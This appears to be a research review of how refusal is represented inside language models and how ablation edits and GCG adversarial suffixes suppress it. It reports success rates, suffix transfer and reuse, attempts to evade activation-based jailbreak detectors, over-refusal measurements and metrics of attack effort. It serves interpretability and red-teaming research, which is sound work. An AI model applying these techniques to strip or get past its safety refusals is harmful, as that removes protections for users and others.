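Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and the next layer adds half the $v$ component to the $r$ component, raising it to 3. If researchers ablate $v$ before that layer, the layer adds nothing and the $r$ component stays at 1. Ablating $v$ therefore cuts the final $r$ component by two-thirds, even though $v$ and $r$ are orthogonal.

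Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that is orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful requests, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. If $x_{\text{abl}(v)}^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ when $v$ has been ablated throughout the network, then $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

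$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(r)}, v\big)$$

Ablating one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. The search penalised violations of this condition, so the directions it found satisfy it approximately.

The team found several such directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Each was generally less effective than the last, but all were clearly more effective than random directions. Ablating more of them together raised the success rate on Gemma 2 2B. With four or more, it was higher than with difference-in-means ablation, although further directions added little. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

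The paper concludes that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Its results show separate signals that all influence refusal, but those signals could feed a single decision later in the network. If two signals each add to the same refusal score, ablating one leaves the other unchanged, and ablating both lowers the score further. The search may also have missed some mechanisms, because it optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which the team generated using the difference-in-means direction.

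### When one direction is not enough

Some newer models keep refusing after a single direction is removed. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then looked for the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that models answered with harmful information after ablation. The last three columns use directions from the classifier.

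| Model | No ablation | Difference-in-means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to stop most refusals in the smallest Qwen3 model, but not in the two largest. Damage from the edits can't easily explain the results for those two, because ablating up to ten random directions left their refusal rates unchanged. (On the smallest Qwen3 model, random ablation did raise compliance, from 22% to 45%.)

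Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen2.5 7B is almost as large as Qwen3 8B, and a single direction worked on the older Qwen 72B. The Qwen3 models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Winninger calculated the directions from activations at the last token of the prompt. If these models partly decide whether to refuse during their reasoning, those activations could miss part of the decision.

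The number of dimensions found also depends on the search method. When Winninger applied the cone search to Qwen3 8B, five directions gave a 34% success rate, compared with 73% for the classifier's directions. On the 14B model, most refusals remained even with the classifier's five directions. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is too few for that model, but not how many would be enough.

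It is also unclear whether all five directions represent refusal. When Winninger added them to Qwen3 8B's activations on harmless prompts, the first reliably caused refusal. The second did so for some prompts but soon produced nonsense, and the others had little or no effect. The later directions therefore don't have both properties that Wollschläger and colleagues require. Winninger also warns that the judges' scores could change with the wording of their instructions.

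Newer models are not always harder to edit in this way. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Young also notes that a model can resist an edit even if its refusal isn't spread over more dimensions, for instance if later layers compensate for what the edit removed.

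### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as questions with missing information or tasks they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety and content-policy refusals were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or tasks the model couldn't perform.

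Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% would hide most differences between the directions, but the researchers saw a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. For example, the direction calculated from questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human.

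Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On Gemma, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals in a test covering all the categories, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of categories stopped 81.1%. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39.1% and 69.5%. On Qwen 7B, removing one category's direction stopped 73.5%, compared with 87.1% for the mixture.

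A shared component could explain both results. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding one pushes activations half as far along the other, so doubling the amount added makes up the difference. Ablation can't be strengthened in the same way. By the formula above, removing one direction takes away only 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 25%, of an activation that lies along the other. The average of 11 directions with these similarities has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with each of them, so removing it takes away about 55%. The real directions aren't so evenly spaced, but the calculation shows how different categories can share one control.

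Joad and colleagues found further evidence that different kinds of refusal share features, using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger set was active in only one or a few.

Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, seems to have a different structure from refusal of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama 3.1 8B using tasks such as translating violent text or judging its sentiment. One direction captured 79.7% of the variation among the harmful-refusal directions for different tasks. Over-refusal directions varied more between tasks and needed more dimensions to describe. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine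 similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction.

Ablating the harmful-refusal direction cut harmful refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. The two kinds of refusal therefore overlap, but this edit removes a larger share of correct refusals than of mistaken ones. The main dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks, although a larger set of tasks reportedly showed a similar pattern.

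A model can also refuse because someone has told it to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling et al., 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals that follow an instruction to refuse everything. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control, beyond which more dimensions add little or no improvement.

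One dimension was enough to control refusal of harmful requests in both models tested, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and several different directions gave similar control. Even five dimensions weren't enough to control refusals in general. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, ablating the safety direction did little to stop them. Some disagreements over how many dimensions refusal has may therefore arise because researchers are studying different kinds of refusal. But the results come from only two small models, so they don't establish what happens in larger ones like Qwen3 14B.

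### Harmfulness and refusal

Difference-in-means compares harmful prompts, which models usually refuse, with harmless ones, which they usually answer. The resulting direction could therefore reflect either harmfulness or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

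One study compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, positions that Cao and colleagues later used to study fine-tuned models. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the template, their activations were closer to those of requests the model answered. Activations at the earlier position seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the later position whether the model will refuse.

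Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the usual reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

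A reader discussing the researchers' LessWrong post about the paper objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal and that a refusal direction should make the model decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction might work more shallowly, by eliciting the words the model uses to refuse. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but the refusal direction may represent refusal phrases rather than a decision to decline.

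The harmfulness direction may also partly reflect which token a request ends with, if harmful and harmless requests tend to end differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a similar direction at the end of the request in 75 trained models, and in 71 of them the measurement depended largely on the request's last token. This is less of a problem for the test with the added question, because there the direction changed the model's answer about harm.

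*HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

### One mechanism or several

The results on small and medium-sized models fit a single refusal mechanism fairly well. One dimension is usually enough to control refusals of harmful requests, directions for different categories have similar effects when added, and many categories share the same internal features. Even if the model used only one direction, partly overlapping directions could still produce a refusal cone.

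But a single mechanism doesn't easily explain why ablating the safety direction leaves instructed refusals in place, or why the larger Qwen3 models still refuse after one direction is removed. The representationally independent directions also show that at least some signals can change without affecting the others.

Several signals may feed into a largely shared refusal response, which would explain most of the evidence. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of structure in Llama 3.1 8B by analysing how extra safety training on jailbreaks changed the model's activations. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions, orthogonal to it, responded to features such as role-play or a fictional setting, and some strengthened the dominant direction while others weakened it.

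On this view, the number of directions depends partly on where researchers intervene. They may find one direction if they edit the shared response and several if they edit the signals that feed it. The number may also depend on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the simple geometry of one small model to training examples in which refusals began in similar ways, so refusal need not be low-dimensional in general.

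### Why a simple direction can be hard to reach

Even if one direction controls refusal, finding text that moves activations along it can be difficult. In the HarmBench comparison, ablating one direction without a system prompt succeeded on 79.9% of requests for Llama-2 7B and 74.8% for Qwen 7B. GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, succeeded on 34.5% and 79.5%. The GCG tests included the models' system prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but GCG was clearly less successful on Llama-2 than on Qwen, even though ablation had similar success rates on both.

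Part of the reason is that ablation edits every token at every layer, while a suffix can affect refusal only through its own tokens and those that follow. Each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the request's activations.

Like the prefix loss, the component along $r$ can have local minima. If lowering it requires two particular token changes at once, a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck, even though refusal depends on a single number.

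*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a more general difference between editing activations and writing prompts. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can produce only a countable set of activations. Activations can take a continuous range of values, so most possible activations match no prompt. Under mild assumptions about the model, adding a steering direction almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can reproduce exactly. The paper therefore warns against treating the ease of steering a model as evidence that it is vulnerable to prompts.

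The theorem doesn't show that a model is safe from jailbreak prompts either. A model can stop refusing over a whole region of activation space, and prompts may reach that region even if none of them reproduces a steered activation exactly.

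## How suffixes move activations away from refusal

Researchers can stop a model from refusing by editing its activations directly, but an attacker who can only write text has to change them through tokens. Successful suffixes lower the component of the activations along the refusal direction, and on most models tested, the size of the drop predicts fairly well which requests a suffix works on. But a suffix is much less precise than directional ablation because it also changes many other things, and it can't alter what the model has already computed about the request.

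### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing a wide range of requests. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, each unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length as a control for the effect of adding text. For each version, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt.

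The similarity was high for the unaltered requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen for 128 harmless requests.

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The team then projected every head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most along it on harmful requests. These heads normally attend mainly to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, their attention shifted to the suffix, and they contributed much less along the refusal direction.

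An attention head's weights add up to 1, so any weight on the suffix comes from other tokens. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the request, which carries 5 units along the refusal direction, and 0.2 on template tokens that carry none. The head adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 units. If 0.6 of the weight moves from the request to a suffix that also carries none, the head adds only 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit. The head adds less even though the suffix has no component against the refusal direction and the request's own activations haven't changed.

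Results from one suffix on one small model can't show that suffixes generally work this way, and a suffix that works on so many requests may not be typical. The attention shift and the drop in refusal also occurred together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Restoring the original attention and checking whether refusal returns would be a stronger test of causation.

Other suffixes probably cause this attention shift too. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that, in Gemma 2 2B, suffixes that work on many requests tend to pull strongly on the model's attention.

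### Connectivity, push and shift

Ball and colleagues measured the effect of suffixes on a much larger scale. For a request with activation $a$, a suffix that changes it to $a'$, and a refusal direction $r$ of length 1, they used three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity, $a \cdot r$, is how strongly the request expresses the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push, $a \cdot r - a' \cdot r$, is how far the suffix lowers that component.
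- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions:

$$\big\| \big(a' - (a' \cdot r)\,r\big) - \big(a - (a \cdot r)\,r\big) \big\|$$

In the two-number example from the first section, a suffix moved the activation from (4, 2) to (3, −1), with $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

The team ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimized for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A suffix transfers when it works on one of these other requests. A language model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

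Some requests were vulnerable to many different suffixes. Some suffixes also worked on many requests, and a suffix could even fail on the request it was optimized for but succeed on others. In that case, GCG had found a string that weakens refusal in general, even though the run that produced it would count as a failure.

### Which suffixes transfer

To see which quantities matter, the team fitted a logistic regression. If $p$ is the probability that a suffix works on a request, the model is

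$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{connectivity} + \beta_2\,\text{push} + \beta_3\,\text{shift} + \dots$$

The remaining terms account for interactions between the three quantities and for unexplained differences in how often particular requests and suffixes succeed. The team rescaled each quantity so that one unit is one standard deviation. The table gives the coefficients, first with each quantity on its own and then with all three together. The last row shows how much of the variation the three quantities and their interactions explain.

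| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Connectivity, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

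All the coefficients for push and shift are statistically significant. When connectivity is the only predictor, it is significant only for Vicuna, but in the joint regression it is significant for every model except Llama 3.2.

A larger push is associated with a higher chance of success on every model. The coefficient of 3.05 for Qwen means that one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21. For a pair that is average in every respect, the fitted model predicts a success rate of about 3%, which rises to 39% with the extra push.

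The refusal component that remains after the suffix is connectivity minus push. If the model refuses when too much remains, then for a given push, requests that start with a larger component should be harder to jailbreak. The negative coefficients for connectivity when it is fitted jointly with push are consistent with this. Connectivity alone predicts little on three of the models, perhaps because suffixes also tend to push requests that start with a larger component further.

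Orthogonal shift looks important on its own, especially for Llama 2, but most of its effect there disappears once the regression includes push. This would happen if suffixes that move activations a long way tend to move them both along the refusal direction and orthogonal to it. Shift's apparent effect would then come mostly from its correlation with push. The results for Qwen and Llama 2 are therefore close to what a single refusal direction would produce.

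This account fits Llama 3.2 much less well. The coefficient for shift is half as large as the one for push, and the three quantities explain only 19% of the variation. One extra standard deviation of push raises an average pair's chance of success from about 0.14% to 0.41%. Successes were rare on this model, so the regression had few successful cases to fit. But the explained share rises to 66% when the regression also accounts for other differences between requests and between suffixes, so much of what decides success on Llama 3.2 seems to lie outside the three quantities.

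The team measured push on the same request whose answer they were predicting, at a token after the suffix, when the model is about to respond, so even a strong link between the refusal component at that point and refusal itself isn't surprising. The regression supports the view that successful suffixes act through the refusal direction, but it doesn't show which strings of tokens produce a large push, and finding those is the hard part of a search.

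### Transfer between topics and models

There is only weak evidence that suffixes transfer mainly between requests on similar topics. Ball and colleagues found that the similarity between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer, and less than 1% when they measured similarity with a separate model trained to compare sentences.

Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2, which the paper describes as the more strongly aligned of the two. Suffixes that can overcome stronger refusal may push activations further than a weaker model requires. Push measured on Qwen also helped predict whether Llama 3.2's suffixes would succeed there. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no coefficient was significant, probably because so few suffixes succeeded.

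### Changing the push on purpose

Correlations like these could arise without push causing success, so Ball and colleagues also tried changing the quantities. They had Vicuna write ten rewordings of each request and found that wordings with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak. The change in connectivity correlated with the change in success at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, accounting for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

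Another test, on 20 requests to Llama 3.2, altered GCG's loss to reward either push or shift. Rewarding push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% across 40,000 pairs of suffixes and requests. Rewarding shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, but across only 2,000 pairs, so successes rose from 29 to 53. These are the best results from six strengths of each reward, so they probably overstate the benefit. The strongest rewards led to lower success rates than ordinary GCG.

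The gains were in the expected direction, but about 97% of the pairs still failed. Push predicts success least well on Llama 3.2, so rewarding push might help more on the other models. The small gains may also mean that a large push is hard to find even when the loss rewards it, since the search must still choose among the same discrete tokens.

### Reaching an independent refusal direction

These experiments all use the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that control refusal when ablated and are representationally independent of this one. Such a direction could be an artifact of editing activations if it lies in a part of activation space that no text reaches.

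To find out, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded suffixes for suppressing the first of these independent directions. The resulting suffixes made the direction much weaker in the activations, which shows that input text can suppress it. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, similar to the success rate from ablating the direction.

Despite the similar rates, the suffixes may not have worked by suppressing the independent direction. The loss still contained the usual term for a target prefix, and ordinary GCG suffixes can jailbreak a model with that term alone. The suffixes may also have reduced activations along the difference-in-means direction. To separate the two effects, researchers would need suffixes that suppress only one of the directions.

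### A search aimed at refusal itself

Cakar and colleagues went further and dropped the target prefix. They ran GCG on Llama-2 7B with five losses that depended only on the activations' component along the refusal direction. With four of the losses, they tried to bring this component to zero, measured at a single layer, at a single token position, at a single layer and position, or as an average over all layers and positions. With the fifth, they also used a single layer and position but tried to make the component negative.

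The team optimized one suffix per version and tested it on requests not used in the search. Directional ablation is also a single change applied to every request, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The table gives the success rate under each of three judges: a list of refusal phrases, the safety classifier Llama Guard, and HarmBench's classifier.

| Method | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
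|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GCG with a target prefix | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One position, all layers | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One layer, all positions | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One layer and position, negative | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| One layer and position, zero | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All layers and positions | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Directional ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

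When success was measured by the absence of listed refusal phrases, the best suffix scored 0.91, close to ablation's 0.98. When it was measured by HarmBench's classifier, ablation scored 0.62 and no suffix scored above 0.04. Almost all of the suffixes' apparent successes were answers that avoided the listed phrases but gave no harmful content.

### Two abstracts with opposite conclusions

Cakar and colleagues hoped that ranking the five losses would show where refusal is represented. The abstract of the version they published in June 2026 reports that suppressing refusal across all layers and positions works better than targeting one layer and position, and concludes that safety representations are distributed. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an undated abstract with otherwise nearly the same wording, reports that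 targeting a single layer and position works better, and concludes that the representations are localized.

The ranking of the losses in the published table depends on the judge. The loss that covers all layers and positions ranks first when judged by refusal phrases or Llama Guard, but the loss for one layer and position ranks first under HarmBench's classifier, at 0.04 against 0.01. Each row comes from a single suffix, so another run of the search could change the order under any of the judges.

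Even a stable ranking of the losses wouldn't show where refusal is represented. A loss that covers more of the network may just give the search a better signal, as the published paper acknowledges. The losses that cover several layers also apply a direction found at one layer to all the others, where it may represent something different. The suffix doesn't change the request's activations or their part of the loss, so comparing the losses can't show whether refusal is spread over the request.

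### Why suffixes fall short of ablation

The figures 0.62 and 0.04 come from two ways of trying to remove the refusal component. Ablation removes it from every token of the answer as the model writes. Even if a suffix keeps the component low at the last template token, each new token of the answer can attend to the request, so the component may return partway through. This seems to happen when a model gives the target prefix and then declines.

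Ablation also leaves the rest of an activation intact at the point where it acts. A suffix that moves the activation equally far from refusal usually shifts it in orthogonal directions too, which may damage information the model needs to answer. If the attention heads that read the request now attend to the suffix's gibberish, the model may lose track of the question and give an answer that contains neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful.

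A weak search could also explain part of the gap, since Cakar and colleagues ran each search for only 200 steps. We also can't tell from success rates alone whether the suffixes failed to remove the refusal component or removed it and still got no harmful answer. If they failed to remove it, the difficulty lies in steering activations through tokens. If they removed it, a low refusal component at the measured positions isn't enough to make Llama-2 comply. Measuring how much of the component remained for each failed request would help distinguish these cases.

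### Activations that match neither group

In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, the suffix lowered the refusal component to the level of harmless requests. This doesn't establish that the model represented the harmful requests as harmless, because two prompts can have the same refusal component and differ in thousands of others, or match at one layer and differ at the next.

In Llama-3 8B, requests with GCG suffixes seem to produce activations unlike those of either ordinary harmful requests or harmless ones. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) measured how strongly prompts expressed the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. A test calibrated only on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of them, flagged 88% of 50 prompts with GCG suffixes as outliers from both groups.

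Some of this may happen with any unusual text. The same test flagged every harmful request written in Zulu or encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Testing random suffixes as well would show how much of the abnormality comes from gibberish and how much from the push against refusal.

### The early signal that remains

Even a successful suffix leaves the activations at the request's own tokens unchanged. Hu, Wang and colleagues investigated what those activations contain in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026). They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a key word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They then copied the activations at one token, in a few layers, from the harmful run into the harmless run and checked whether the model now refused.

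Copying the activation of the harmful word often caused a refusal, as expected, since this replaces the cake with the bomb. Copying the activations of the next token from the middle layers also often caused a refusal, even though that token was the same in both versions, while copying them from the early layers had little effect. The effect of copying faded over later tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

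A larger test used 160 pairs on two 3-billion-parameter models. On Llama 3.2 3B, copying the token after the harmful word produced refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token. When the team copied six neighbouring tokens at once, the last position did slightly better, but the prompts were so short that those six tokens often included the earlier ones.

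This experiment shows that the early activations are enough to cause a refusal, but not that they contain a decision to refuse. They may only record that the request is harmful, with the decision coming later. That reading would fit Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal. It would also fit earlier work that Arditi and colleagues cite, which found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

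The architecture guarantees that the early pattern persists. Hu and colleagues tested whether the pattern can still be recognised in a prompt with a suffix, using a detector that reads activations across many tokens and layers. They trained it on ordinary prompts, after filtering out known jailbreaks. The table compares it with a simpler test that uses only the last token's component along a refusal direction. Both had thresholds that would wrongly flag 10% of a set of safe requests chosen to look harmful.

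| Model and detector | Harmful requests flagged | Requests with GCG suffixes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, many tokens | 99.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, last token | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, many tokens | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last token | 13.3% | 0.4% |

On Qwen, the suffixes almost completely removed the signal at the last token, but the larger detector, which also uses the request's activations, still caught most of the prompts. The Llama result is less informative because the last-token test missed most harmful requests even without a suffix. The larger detector also did somewhat worse on prompts with suffixes, although the request's activations were unchanged. The suffix adds its own activations, which can lower the detector's score without erasing the signal in the request.

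The same team also ran a search on 70 requests, trying to jailbreak Qwen2.5 7B and lower the detector's score at the same time. Harmful answers fell from 25.7% with ordinary GCG to 7.0%. In one case, the model treated a request about manipulating financial markets as a question about programming. The team argues that the early pattern can't be hidden without destroying the request's meaning. However, the runs were short, and the search could have done worse simply because two goals are harder to meet than one.

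### Shared compliance directions

If suffixes have to produce much the same change whatever the request, then a suffix found for one request should be a good place to start on another. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, tested this idea. They defined an attack's direction at layer $l$ as the average change it makes to the activations:

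$$\Delta a^{(l)} = \text{mean}\big(a^{(l)} \text{ with attack}\big) - \text{mean}\big(a^{(l)} \text{ without attack}\big)$$

They then averaged it over the layers. As GCG ran on different requests to Llama-2 7B, the directions became very similar and moved further from refusal. The paper calls the shared direction a compliance direction.

Part of the similarity between the attacks' directions may come from the presence of gibberish rather than from compliance, since adding any string of gibberish probably changes activations in some common way. But that wouldn't explain why the directions moved further from refusal as the search went on, because a suffix was there from the start.

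The starting suffix had a large effect on the search. From an arbitrary string, GCG succeeded on half of 50 requests to Llama-2, and the successful runs took a median of 185 steps. From a randomly chosen suffix already optimized for another request, it succeeded on 78%, with a median of 122 steps. From the best-matched suffixes, it succeeded on every request, with a median of two steps.

A median of two steps means that for many of these requests the starting suffix, found for an earlier request, worked or nearly worked before the search changed anything. So most of the hundreds of steps in a run from an arbitrary string go to finding a suffix that moves activations along the shared direction, and comparatively few go to adapting it to the particular request. An attacker can do most of this work on the early requests and reuse the resulting suffixes on later ones. The step counts exclude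 the work of finding the earlier suffixes, so they understate the effort of attacking a single request from scratch.

The search in this experiment also tested far fewer candidates per step than GCG usually does, which makes a good starting point more important. LeVi and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the reused suffixes may have obtained much less harmful content than the 100% success rate suggests.

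Across all the starting points, runs that began with a lower loss tended to need fewer steps, with a correlation of 0.46. That leaves about 79% of the variation in steps unexplained, so two suffixes with the same starting loss can still need very different numbers of steps. Some of the correlation may also reflect the advantage of reused suffixes over arbitrary strings, because the calculation pools different kinds of starting point.

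## How attack effort varies across requests and models

On a single model, one harmful request can take hundreds of times as much attack effort as another. Average effort also differs widely between models of about the same size. Findings conflict on whether larger models are harder to jailbreak, partly because researchers measure effort in different ways and compare models that differ in more than size.

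### What a fixed budget hides

Two models can have the same attack success rate after one attempt but very different rates after many. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of requests at the first attempt on each model. On the first model, every request has a 10% chance per attempt. On the second, the attack always succeeds on one request in ten and never on the others. After 30 attempts, the attack's success rate is 96% on the first model (1 − 0.9^30) and still 10% on the second.

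A large budget also hides differences, because a request that succeeds immediately counts the same as one that succeeds on the last attempt. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by running a search on each of 100 harmful requests until it succeeded, for 40 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the number of rounds for six of these models, where a round is up to ten optimization steps.

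| Model | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.59 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 4.46 | 316 |
| MiMo 7B, base | 1 | 5.33 | 196 |
| MiMo 7B, after reinforcement learning | 2 | 16.90 | 926 |
| Gemma 7B | 26 | 55.35 | 250 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31 | 64.96 | 402 |

On Mistral, at least half of the requests took a single round, but one took 316, which was 71% of all the rounds spent on the model. Without that request, Mistral's mean would be 1.31 rounds per request, below Llama 3.1's, so one request makes Mistral look like the harder of the two to jailbreak. On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request needed more than 30 rounds, and a study with a 30-round limit would have counted those requests as failures.

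The search eventually succeeded on every request to every model. It had no limit on rounds and sampled new answers in each round, so some late successes may have come from repeated sampling rather than a better suffix. The same judge helped choose the search's targets and decided when the search had succeeded, so some of the recorded successes may be errors in its judgments.

### Measures that include cost

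Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose subtracting a penalty from each success according to how many steps it took. The score for one request is

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K$ is the number of steps after the first, $N$ is the most allowed, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With their choice of $c = 0.2$, an immediate success scores 1 and one that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The cost-aware success rate is the average score. They count calls to the target model because each call gives a deployed system another chance to notice the attack.

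In tests on three open models, the penalty lowered GCG's success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. It lowered those of PAIR, a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, by 3.4 to 12 points.

We can infer little from these reductions about the effort needed for a first success. PAIR's cost-aware rate is exactly 80% of its ordinary rate on all three models, so every success received the full penalty. For GCG, $K$ is the step with the lowest loss, but an earlier suffix may already have worked. GCG and PAIR steps also aren't comparable, because a GCG step tests many candidates and a PAIR step tests one rewrite. Nobody monitors the calls when an attacker runs GCG on a downloaded copy of a model.

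In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure attack effort by the number of arithmetic operations. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $P$ parameters takes about $2PL$ operations. They plot the success rate against the average computation per request, and summarise the curve by the computation at which half of the requests have succeeded. This puts very different attacks on one scale without requiring anyone to choose a penalty.

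Effort also depended on the topic. On a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, attacks using ready-made templates needed about five times as much computation to reach that halfway point for harassment as for cybercrime. The team suggests that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

Even a full curve describes only one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded.

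### Predicting success over many attempts

If each request has its own chance of success per attempt, the spread of those chances determines how the success rate grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many attempts $N$, the share of requests that have never succeeded is then approximately

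$$C N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants for a given attack, model and judge. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the remaining share by the same factor. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% as many requests unbroken.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to a request's letters succeeded less often at the first attempt than suffixes written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random changes had the higher success rate, and by 1,000 attempts their rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

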